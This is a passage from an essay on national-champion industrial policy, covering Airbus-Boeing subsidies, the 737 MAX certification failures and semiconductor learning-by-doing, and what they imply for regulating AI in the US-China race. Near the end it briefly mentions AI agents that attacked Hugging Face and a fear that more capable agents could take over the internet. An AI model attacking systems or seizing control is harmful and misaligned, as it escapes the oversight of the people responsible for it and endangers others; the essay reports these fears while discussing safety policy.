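Sales of the A300 started slowly. Airbus delivered 4 in 1974, 24 in 1979 and 46 in 1982. In 1983 Boeing delivered 55 of its 767s, and A300 deliveries fell to 21. European subsidies had brought Airbus into the market but hadn't kept Boeing out, whereas the subsidy in Krugman's hypothetical entry example does keep the rival out. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that any gain to Europe from the A300 came because its airlines and passengers paid less, not because Airbus captured rents. In their simulation the overall effect on Europe was small and could be positive or negative,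 depending on the interest rate.

Damien Neven and Paul Seabright were more favourable to Airbus in *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995). They modelled whole families of aircraft, in which experience with one model makes the others cheaper to build, and included the third large manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They found that Europe probably did gain, mostly by taking profit from American firms, while prices fell only modestly. Prices didn't fall further partly because when three firms share a market, each builds fewer aircraft and learns less. This is the best evidence that rent-shifting has worked in practice, but Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, more than thirty years after the governments set it up.

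Much of the subsidy money seems to have reached airlines through lower prices. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit government support and capped launch aid at a third of an aircraft's development cost. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimated the demand for wide-body jets and found that prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement. They would expect a rise of that size if losing subsidies had raised the firms' cost of building one more aircraft by 5%. Buyers also benefited in the invented example, gaining about four times as much from the subsidy as the country that paid it.

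ITIF argues that subsidised overcapacity makes aircraft cheaper now but could leave passengers worse off in the long run, because manufacturers need high profits on current jets to develop new ones. The concern is reasonable, but any firm that wants fewer competitors would be expected to make the same argument.

Irwin and Pavcnik (2004) also simulated the effect of the A380 before it entered service. They predicted that it would cut the Boeing 747's share of the market for long-range wide-bodies by up to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the size of Airbus's discount, and would take even more from Airbus's own wide-bodies. A government that counted every A380 sold as a sale won from Boeing would therefore have badly overestimated the benefit of its loan.

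### Seventeen years at the WTO

In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the 1992 agreement and complained to the WTO about launch aid. The same day, the EU complained about American support for Boeing. WTO judges eventually ruled against both. The American government said the rulings covered $18 billion of subsidised financing for Airbus. In the EU's case, a panel found that Boeing had received at least $5.3 billion in subsidies, about half of it through NASA research.

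Neither side ended its support to the other's satisfaction. Air Freight News reports that the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later. The goods included cheese, tobacco and spirits, so the aircraft dispute also cost distillers and cheesemakers money.

On 15 June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend these tariffs for five years. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2021) said they had also agreed, among other principles, that new aircraft should be financed on market terms. In *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden Jr*, Biden (2021) said the two sides would work together against China's "non-market practices" in the industry. China's state-owned manufacturer Comac was then developing a competitor to the A320 and 737.

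The five-year suspension of US tariffs on EU goods began on 11 July 2021, according to USTR's *Suspension of Action* (2021). Four days before the five years ended, the EU published a regulation that kept its own tariffs suspended. The European Commission's reason was that the United States had not reimposed its tariffs, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026). Gafta's notice to grain traders, *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, says the EU suspension will remain under review. The United States did not officially announce an extension at the time. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that both sides had effectively set the dispute aside for now, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*.

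The aircraft trade dispute may resume. On 9 July 2026 Trump proclaimed that imports of commercial aircraft, engines and parts threatened American national security. He chose negotiations over immediate tariffs and asked for a progress report within 180 days, by early January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026).

A new loan has also revived the old argument over subsidies. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. DW reports that the money is for research and development in civil aviation and defence. Boeing asked the US government to demand to see the terms. The bank called it "a normal loan, carrying interest", but Airbus's finance chief had praised its "highly competitive terms" in a statement quoted by Euronext.

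On 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that his office still had no details and that the loan might violate the 2021 deal. He also called Airbus a "national champion". An EU spokesperson replied that the loan complied with the 2021 terms and was not launch aid for a specific aircraft. Neither side had reimposed tariffs by then, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026), so the truce has lasted beyond its five years. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how the dispute could spread to the wider US-EU trade deal.

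### How Boeing answered the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been leaning towards designing an entirely new jet to replace the 737, which first flew in 1967. Then in July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, and launched the 737 MAX that August.

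The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. The version that entered service relied on a single sensor, so one bad reading could trigger it, and it could activate repeatedly.

Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

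An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checks on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise. Under a system that took effect in 2009, Boeing itself selected and managed the employees who did this work at the company. There were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

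On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA soon estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The United States followed on 13 March and kept the MAX grounded for 20 months.

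### How much of this was rivalry

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a September 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, emphasized that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under tremendous financial pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. It also blamed faulty assumptions about the design, Boeing's concealment of information from the FAA and its customers, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, and Boeing's influence over senior FAA officials.

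Some of their evidence shows how these causes combined. Boeing assumed pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, long enough for the result to be catastrophic. Boeing employees who were authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, but there is no sign they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

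The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published its findings in October 2019. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without updating all the certification documents, so the FAA's engineers didn't fully understand the system they were approving. According to the review, they would probably have examined it more closely if they had understood it. The review also criticised the rules for updated aircraft, which focused on the parts that had changed rather than on how the whole aircraft would behave, and found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing certification work. It paid much less attention to Airbus than to these problems.

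A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation defended the system, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't necessarily have made it safer. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors behind the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance, the crew's handling of the emergency and a replacement sensor that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. American investigators complained that the final Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's performance.

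The timing also makes it harder to claim that foreign rivalry caused the lighter oversight. The FAA created the delegation system in 2005 and Boeing's version began in 2009, before Airbus announced the A320neo. Competitiveness did play some part later. Manufacturers complained that slow certification put them at a disadvantage, and Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more in 2012 and again in October 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash. But the clearest effect of the rivalry was on Boeing, which had stronger reasons to hurry and to avoid simulator training when it was already doing much of the checking itself.

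Airbus faced the same rivalry, and its European regulator also lets manufacturers do much of their own certification work, yet the A320neo had no comparable disaster. So delegation and competition don't always lead to crashes. The MAX crashes also depended on an old airframe and badly designed software that managers concealed. For AI, the case suggests that a government should be most careful about trusting a company's own tests when the company is rushing to catch up with a competitor.

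### What it cost the champion

The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion in compensation to airlines, extra production costs and other expenses, not counting lost sales. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, although much of that was compensation it already owed or had paid to airlines.

Lighter oversight saved Boeing far less than that. Customers had ordered about 5,000 MAX jets by the time of the second crash. Even if Boeing had promised all of them the same discount as Southwest, $1 million per plane, which is unlikely, requiring simulator training would have cost it about $5 billion. The eventual repair to MCAS was mainly a software change that made the system compare two sensors, activate only once and let the pilots overpower it. A slower and more thorough certification would also have lost Boeing some sales to Airbus,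 but Boeing lost those sales anyway.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

The MAX was only one cause of Boeing's decline. The pandemic cut demand in 2020, manufacturing defects delayed the 787, and a strike stopped most of Boeing's production for weeks in 2024. But the decision to regulate Boeing leniently also contributed to its falling far behind Airbus, after the two had been level.

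Boeing recovered much of its lost business. In 2025 it won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018. Airlines had few alternatives, because Airbus had already sold most of the narrow-body jets it could build for years ahead. When an industry has only two manufacturers, customers have limited power to punish a careless one.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, manufacturers must disclose systems that can act without the pilots, and the FAA can fine managers who put pressure on certification staff. The law also set a two-year deadline, after which newly certified aircraft would need a more modern system for alerting the crew to faults. As the deadline approached, Boeing had not finished certifying the two remaining versions of the MAX, and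 it warned that it might cancel one of them. In December 2022, less than four years after the second crash, Congress again relaxed a safety requirement to help its national champion. It exempted both versions, but this time it required Boeing to make other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet in return.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual jets again, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019. In October it raised the production cap to 42 a month.

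### How aircraft differ from AI

Engineers know most of the ways an airliner can fail. A regulator can ask what happens if a sensor breaks, and the manufacturer can calculate the answer or test it. No one has a comparable list of failures for a frontier AI model, whose developers often discover what it can do only after training it. The FAA and its predecessors have approved aircraft designs since the 1920s, whereas the main frontier AI laws are a year or two old and don't require approval before release. The MAX shows that even an experienced regulator with strong powers can miss a dangerous system when it relies on the manufacturer's description, so an inexperienced regulator with weaker powers would presumably miss more.

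Crashes are also impossible to hide. Independent investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find, and the public knew about MCAS within weeks of the Lion Air crash. Harm from AI is harder to trace, so if lighter oversight of AI failed, it could take longer for anyone to correct it.

Boeing also had much stronger private reasons for safety than OpenAI had to protect Hugging Face. It could expect crash victims' families and its own customers to sue, and passengers don't willingly board an aircraft they think is dangerous. These reasons still weren't enough, because Boeing's managers misjudged the risk, and a company that doesn't believe a disaster will happen won't spend much to avoid liability for one.

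Most of the 346 people who died in the crashes were not Americans. A government acting alone has most reason to relax a rule in a case like this, where a domestic company profits from faster certification and the worst of the harm falls abroad. No government took the United States to the WTO over the certification, but foreign regulators had a more direct remedy. Under mutual recognition agreements, they had normally accepted FAA certificates with limited checks of their own, and after the crashes they stopped doing so for the MAX. European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews, and Chinese airlines did not fly the aircraft commercially again until January 2023. Strict regulation at home had helped Boeing export its aircraft, because FAA approval opened markets abroad.

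A manufacturer with a laxer certificate would sell fewer jets, which helps explain why neither the United States nor Europe openly adopted weaker design standards to win customers for its manufacturer during their 17-year fight over subsidies. Boeing and Airbus compete on price, fuel consumption and government money, but under nearly the same airworthiness rules. Each side's regulator also takes part in approving the other's aircraft.

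Chinese aircraft are subject to the same rules. Comac's C919 has carried passengers in China since 2023, but European and American airlines can't operate it until their own regulators approve it. In 2025 the head of the European aviation regulator said European approval would take another three to six years. In this industry, at least, easier rules at home don't give a Chinese company an advantage in Western markets.

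AI has no equivalent of aircraft certification yet. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but it relies mostly on developers' own evaluations. Withholding approval would also achieve less than it does with aircraft, because anyone with enough computing power could secretly download and run an unapproved open-weight model. A laboratory that trains a model for its own use, or for its government's, also doesn't need foreign customers to trust it.

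## Semiconductors: learning, protection and public money

David Sacks's hope that the world will run on American AI assumes that an early lead lasts. In the chip industry, it might last because of what economists call learning by doing. The more of a product a firm has made, the less each further unit costs. Chipmakers etch many chips at once onto a disc of silicon, and a little dust or a small timing error can ruin them. As many as 90% of the first chips of a new design may not work. Engineers find the causes largely by trial and error, and the failure rate can eventually drop below 10%.

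Economists usually assume that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time a firm's total output to date doubles. If Q is everything the firm has made so far, and k and b are constants, then:

Unit cost = k × Q^(−b)

Learning rate (the fall in cost per doubling) = 1 − 2^(−b)

Suppose the learning rate is 20%, which means b is about 0.32, and a chip costs $10 once the firm has made a million. It then costs $8 after 2 million, $6.40 after 4 million and $5.12 after 8 million. A rival that has made only a million still pays $10 per chip. The leader can charge $9, earn a good profit, take most of the sales and learn still more.

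Learning alone doesn't justify government help, because a firm can sell at a loss now and earn the money back later. Morris Chang, who later founded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, ran an American chip business this way in the late 1960s. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2025) quotes an interview in which he recalled cutting prices every quarter, even when the market didn't demand it. A government needs another reason to step in, such as rents the home firm could take from a foreign one, or knowledge that spreads to other firms at home.

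### A protected market for memory chips

American firms dominated computer memory until the late 1970s. The 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, was the first that Japan exported on a large scale. American firms held an estimated 88% of the American market for it but only about 13% of Japan's. Chips are cheap to ship and one firm's 16K chip was much like another's, so American producers concluded from this gap that Japan's market was closed.

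Baldwin and Krugman (1986) built a model in *Market Access and International Competition* to find out how much this mattered. In the model, six identical American firms and three identical Japanese firms each decide how much capacity to commit to the 16K chip for its whole commercial life. A firm gets a higher share of working chips as it makes more batches, and it divides its output between Japan and the rest of the world. The model reproduced the low American share of the Japanese market only with a barrier equal to a tariff of about 26%. Japan's official tariff was 12% in 1978 and 4.2% from 1982, according to Douglas Irwin in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. If the barrier existed, most of it must therefore have been informal. American firms suspected that the big Japanese electronics companies, which both made and used chips, were buying from one another with their government's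 encouragement.

Baldwin and Krugman then removed the barrier and ran the model again. No Japanese firm entered the market. Without protected sales at home, Japanese firms would have made fewer chips, which would have raised their costs and reduced their sales further. A seventh American firm entered instead, and prices fell by about 7% in Japan and 12% elsewhere.

In the model, protection created an export industry, as supporters of national champions would hope, but it made Japan poorer. The Japanese firms only broke even, so they earned no rents to offset the higher prices that Japanese buyers paid, and Japan's total gain from the chip was about 5% lower than under free trade. If both countries had shut out each other's chips, both would have lost, and prices in Japan would have risen by more than 40%.

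The model has serious weaknesses, most of which Baldwin and Krugman pointed out themselves. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs by assuming that every firm broke even. They measured the Japanese barrier by assuming that American firms would otherwise have competed in Japan as they did at home, so the 26% includes anything else that kept American sales low. With learning this strong, ordinary Cournot competition would have supported only about two firms. To explain why there were nine, Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely, and they had no good explanation for that.

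Their most important simplification was to treat the 16K chip in isolation. A loss on one chip could be a good investment if the experience helps with the next. Japanese firms did take 70% of the early market for the 64K chip, and a slump in 1985 drove every American firm except Texas Instruments and Micron out of selling memory on the open market.

### How much of the learning leaks

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested whether experience carries over, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms of seven generations of memory chip between 1974 and 1992. They also had no cost data and inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming Cournot competition. The learning rate averaged 20%, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others. (Irwin and Klenow thought the figure of 28% in earlier work rested on poor evidence. Baldwin and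 Krugman had used 0.28 as the exponent b, which gives a learning rate of about 18%, so their result doesn't depend on unusually fast learning.)

Experience with one generation of chips clearly helped with the next in only two of the seven cases. Between the 16K and 64K chips, seven firms without that experience entered the market and five left. Since each generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived.

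Later studies found that more of the learning carries over. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found pervasive learning between generations of another kind of memory chip. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studied foundries, factories that make chips designed by other companies, using about 17,000 survey responses from their customers between 2004 and 2019. It found that experience with one technology lowers a foundry's costs in others. Even so, Japan lost its dominance of memory chips to South Korean firms in the 1990s. Elpida, Japan's last large maker of DRAM memory chips, went bankrupt in 2012 and became part of Micron.

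All three studies found that learning crosses borders. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one, whether that other firm was domestic or foreign. In the example above, if the firm that has made 1 million chips also gets 30% of the benefit of its rival's 8 million, its costs are about a third higher than its rival's instead of nearly double.

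Goldberg and colleagues put the learning rate at 22% and found that a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount made abroad. Their result is rather sensitive to how they set up the model. Their estimate in October 2025 was 44%, and the estimate drops to about 4.5% when the model excludes spillovers between technologies or countries. They also infer learning across borders partly from latecomers' low entry prices, which could also reflect early subsidies.

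Leaks of know-how to a foreign firm weaken the case for helping a home firm's production, as they do for its research. In the Cournot example, the foreign firm's sales depend twice as much on its own cost as on the home firm's, so if experience saves the home firm a dollar per unit and the foreign firm 50 cents, the foreign firm's sales don't fall. The same reasoning applies to a safety rule that slows the home firm's learning. The table shows what the country loses for each dollar that slower learning adds to the home firm's costs, when the two firms are equal and the change is small.

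| Share of the learning that reaches the foreign firm | Cost to the home country of a dollar of lost learning |
|---|---|
| None | $1.33 |
| 14% (Goldberg and colleagues) | $1.24 |
| 30% (Irwin and Klenow) | $1.13 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| All | $0.67 |

Goldberg and colleagues stress that these leaks aren't automatic, because firms choose whether to license technology, form joint ventures and hire foreign engineers. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had generous government support and American partners willing to share technology. China spent heavily for decades, though not unusually so for the size of its market, and for a long time it failed to attract the partners it wanted.

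### The 1986 agreement and SEMATECH

The United States responded to Japan's success in memory chips with trade policy and then with public money. In 1986 it pressed Japan into an agreement to stop selling chips below cost anywhere in the world and to help foreign firms win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Irwin and Klenow found that the agreement had roughly the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese firms' costs of making 64K and 256K chips.

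Most of the benefit went to the Japanese firms. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) points out that the price floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90% of which were Japanese. The floor didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory for less than their American competitors. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. American computer makers eventually objected, and the two governments dropped the price provisions when they renegotiated the agreement in 1991.

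The agreement may have helped Micron survive, and non-Japanese firms reached 20% of the Japanese market at the end of 1992. But the policy mainly increased foreign firms' rents, although it was meant to take rents from them.

In 1987 fourteen American chip companies formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, and the government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, estimated that members' total research spending fell by about $300 million a year compared with non-members. It should have risen if the subsidy had led companies to do more of the research that also benefits others. Members probably stopped duplicating one another's experiments, which saved money, but companies have good reason to arrange that among themselves without public money. The estimate isn't very secure, since the data covered only six of the fourteen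 members and the companies had chosen to join.

AI laboratories could cut the cost of complying with a testing rule in a similar way, by developing tests for dangerous abilities together, and a regulator could then keep the rule.

### From the CHIPS Act to a stake in Intel

By 2020, American companies designed many of the world's best chips but relied on Taiwan to make them. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided tens of billions of dollars in grants and loans for factories and research, plus a tax credit for new factories, according to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry*. The credit began at 25% of a factory's cost, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025.

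The clearest early success belongs to a foreign company, TSMC, which received a grant of up to $6.6 billion. It brought its existing experience to Arizona, began volume production there at the end of 2024, and said that its yields were comparable to those in Taiwan. The subsidy helped to put a factory on American soil, but the profits and much of the knowledge still belong to TSMC.

Intel, the American champion, won a larger grant of up to $7.9 billion, but it lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and postponed its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's unpaid grants, together with money from a military chip programme, into a 9.9% stake. The government paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, when the market price was nearly $25. It also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grant money and to share in profits from the subsidised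 projects. Late that year Intel started making chips with its most advanced process in Arizona, and by the end of December its shares had reached about $37.

That was a good investment on paper, but a rising share price doesn't show that the country gained more than it would have from leaving Intel alone. Private investors such as Nvidia, which announced a $5 billion investment in September, had helped push the price up. Owning shares solves one problem with subsidies by giving taxpayers part of any rents they help to create. It also gives the government a financial reason to go easy on the company. If a government owned a tenth of an AI laboratory and a safety rule lowered the value of that stake, it would have to explain the loss to voters.

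The right size for a chip subsidy depends on its purpose. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, modelled competition among foundries and found that the best subsidy is low when trade is unlikely to be disrupted. Much of the case for the CHIPS Act therefore rests on insuring against the loss of access to Taiwan's factories rather than on winning profit from TSMC.

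### What governments did about the rules

Governments helped their chipmakers mostly with money and trade policy, but they also changed some rules. In 1984, at the industry's request, Congress relaxed antitrust law for companies doing joint research, a change that exposed nobody to pollution or accidents. A law that President Biden signed in October 2024 comes closer to relaxing a safety rule.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they fund or approve. CHIPS Act grants brought chip factories under this requirement, and supporters of an exemption warned that reviews could delay construction by years. A 2024 law exempts a subsidised plant if construction began before the end of that year, if it receives only loans or loan guarantees, or if grants cover less than a tenth of the cost. Limits on air and water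 pollution still apply, as do state laws.

Congress therefore removed a duty to study harm but kept the limits on it. The duty came with the subsidy, so an unsubsidised plant on private land might never have needed the review. TSMC, Intel and others were already building when the exemption came, so it is hard to say how much time it saved.

There is better evidence that American chip plants are slow to build. John VerWey, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2021, found that a new plant took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production in the 2010s, up from 665 in the 1990s. Plants in Taiwan and China took eight or nine months less. VerWey partly blamed permits. His study supports the competition argument better than most of the evidence from AI, because it compares American build times with those abroad. However, it doesn't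 separate the effect of permits from other causes, such as the builders' experience, or measure the harm the rules prevented.

Silicon Valley shows what can happen without rules. Early chip plants stored used solvents in underground tanks, which reduced the risk of fire. In 1981 Fairchild Semiconductor discovered that a tank in San Jose had leaked into the groundwater and contaminated a well that supplied nearby homes. Residents reported miscarriages and birth defects. State researchers confirmed that the rates were unusually high, but later studies found that the leak probably didn't explain the excess.

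Investigators soon found leaks at many other sites. Santa Clara County, which includes most of Silicon Valley, has 23 sites on the federal Superfund list of the most contaminated places, more than any other county. Electronics companies contaminated most of them. The clean-up has lasted for decades. In the winter of 2012-13, solvent vapour from an old chip site in Mountain View got into offices that Google was using.

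No government had weakened a rule to help these companies beat Japan. Hardly anyone had thought to regulate the tanks, because the industry looked clean and nobody was testing the groundwater for solvents. From 1983, local and state rules required a second layer of containment and monitoring for leaks. These precautions cost little compared with cleaning an aquifer, but companies had little reason to take them while the damage was invisible, so a duty to monitor would have been most valuable before anyone could prove it was needed.

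South Korea went further in protecting a champion from disclosure. Workers at Samsung's chip plants had developed leukaemia and other diseases, and in 2018 the company apologised and agreed to compensate them. Campaigners had been trying to obtain official records of the chemicals in the plants. In 2019 the National Assembly restricted the release of information about "national core technology", which includes chipmaking. Secrecy protects valuable know-how, but the campaigners objected that the law also made it harder for sick workers to find out what they had been exposed to.

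Lax rules may have helped some countries attract chip production. Goldberg and colleagues list weak environmental regulation among Taiwan's early advantages, along with low wages, an educated population and government support. They don't estimate how much the weak regulation contributed. In their data for 2004 to 2019, Taiwan's production costs were 4% to 7% higher than those of every other producer they studied, after adjusting for wages, quality and experience. The researchers attribute the gap to other countries' subsidies, but it would also reflect any savings from lax rules. Taiwan still made more than half of the chips in their sample, so a cost advantage from weak rules can't have been the main reason for its lead in those years.

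### Does learning in AI stay inside the company?

An AI laboratory also learns by doing. Its engineers find out which experiments fail, how to keep tens of thousands of chips running together and what customers ask for. If this knowledge stayed in the laboratory, an early lead could reinforce itself, as in the memory-chip example. Nobody seems to have measured the spillovers between AI laboratories as Irwin and Klenow did for chipmakers, but they are probably larger, because an idea about how to train a model is easier to copy than a chipmaker's experience with its own machines.

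In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining its training. American laboratories could then learn from DeepSeek. Employees also carry knowledge between companies. California courts generally don't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one laboratory and immediately start at another.

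A competitor can also learn from a finished product. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An AI model's answers reveal more of what makes the model valuable than a photograph of a chip reveals about the chip. A chipmaker can copy a rival's design from the photograph, but it doesn't show how to make the chip without faults.

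Distillation helps a follower catch up but can't by itself put the follower ahead, and a laboratory can block suspicious accounts. A laboratory could also keep its best model private and use it to speed up its own research. The learning would then stay inside the company, and the case for a lasting advantage would be much stronger than it was for memory chips.

When knowledge leaks to competitors, it reduces the benefit of both a subsidy and a weaker safety rule, but the harm from the weaker rule doesn't shrink. That harm may even grow if competitors copy a dangerous ability along with the useful ones.

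Some safety rules protect a laboratory's lead. Requiring a laboratory to guard its model weights costs it money, but a thief who copied them would immediately gain what the laboratory had spent years learning. Relaxing that rule to help the laboratory compete would therefore be self-defeating. Even a rule that delays a model's release partly offsets the harm to the laboratory's lead, because competitors can't distil the model until they can use it.

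## Leading for security instead of profit

At an event in Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Elgan (2026) quotes and disputes this claim in *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*. If Bessent is right, it hardly matters whether American AI companies earn rents, compete on price or have foreign shareholders.

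People who hold this view usually rely on one of two beliefs. One is that the first country to build very capable AI would gain lasting power, because its AI could break into rivals' computers, make their weapons less effective, and improve itself too fast for them to catch up. The other is that somebody will build such AI anyway, and a democracy would use it more safely than China would.

American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues for light regulation on security grounds. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, co-founded the consultancy, which expects AI to speed up battlefield decisions, make missiles more accurate and guide cheap drones in large numbers. Intelligence agencies also use commercial models, so they could miss threats if rules weakened American models while adversaries trained theirs freely. *The AI Race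 Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, goes further and considers moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

Amodei (2026) accepts much of this and still wants more rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that AI companies must slow down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

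But Amodei rejects a pause. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The same essay proposes laws that would require testing, audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Amodei sees the American lead as time to work on safety, while Bessent sees it as something to protect. Both want America ahead, so that goal alone doesn't determine whether a rule should be relaxed.

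Abiri sets out three premises that the case for relaxing rules needs:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow the leader enough to matter.
- A country that gets there first with fewer safeguards is safer than one that takes more care and may come second.

He rejects all three. The second mostly concerns compliance costs and delays, which look small under current laws. In China, Abiri reports, Baidu had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Yet Chinese AI companies grew quickly after Beijing regulated them, as Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. The rules may have slowed that growth, but they didn't prevent it.

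American Global Strategies complains about overregulation in general, but the most specific obstacles it lists are slow permits for power plants and data centres, a shortage of electricity, immigration rules that keep researchers out, and proposed copyright limits on training data. A government could fix all of these without changing any safety rules.

### How long is the lead?

Estimates of the American lead vary widely, partly because people measure it in different units. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares scores, put the best Chinese models 6% behind the best American ones in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily reported a gap of about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), but it is a state newspaper with an interest in the result.

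Others estimate how many months China needs to catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the lead at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) thinks Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

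These figures don't necessarily conflict. When models approach the maximum score on a test, their results bunch together even if one is much better at harder work. A gap of 3% could also represent a month of progress or a year, depending on how fast the field is moving. And outsiders can only compare models they can use, so the scores understate the lead of a laboratory that keeps its best system private.

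The gap in computing power is wider and easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). It counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and then estimated how many of Huawei's chips would fill them. The site has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the largest site's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

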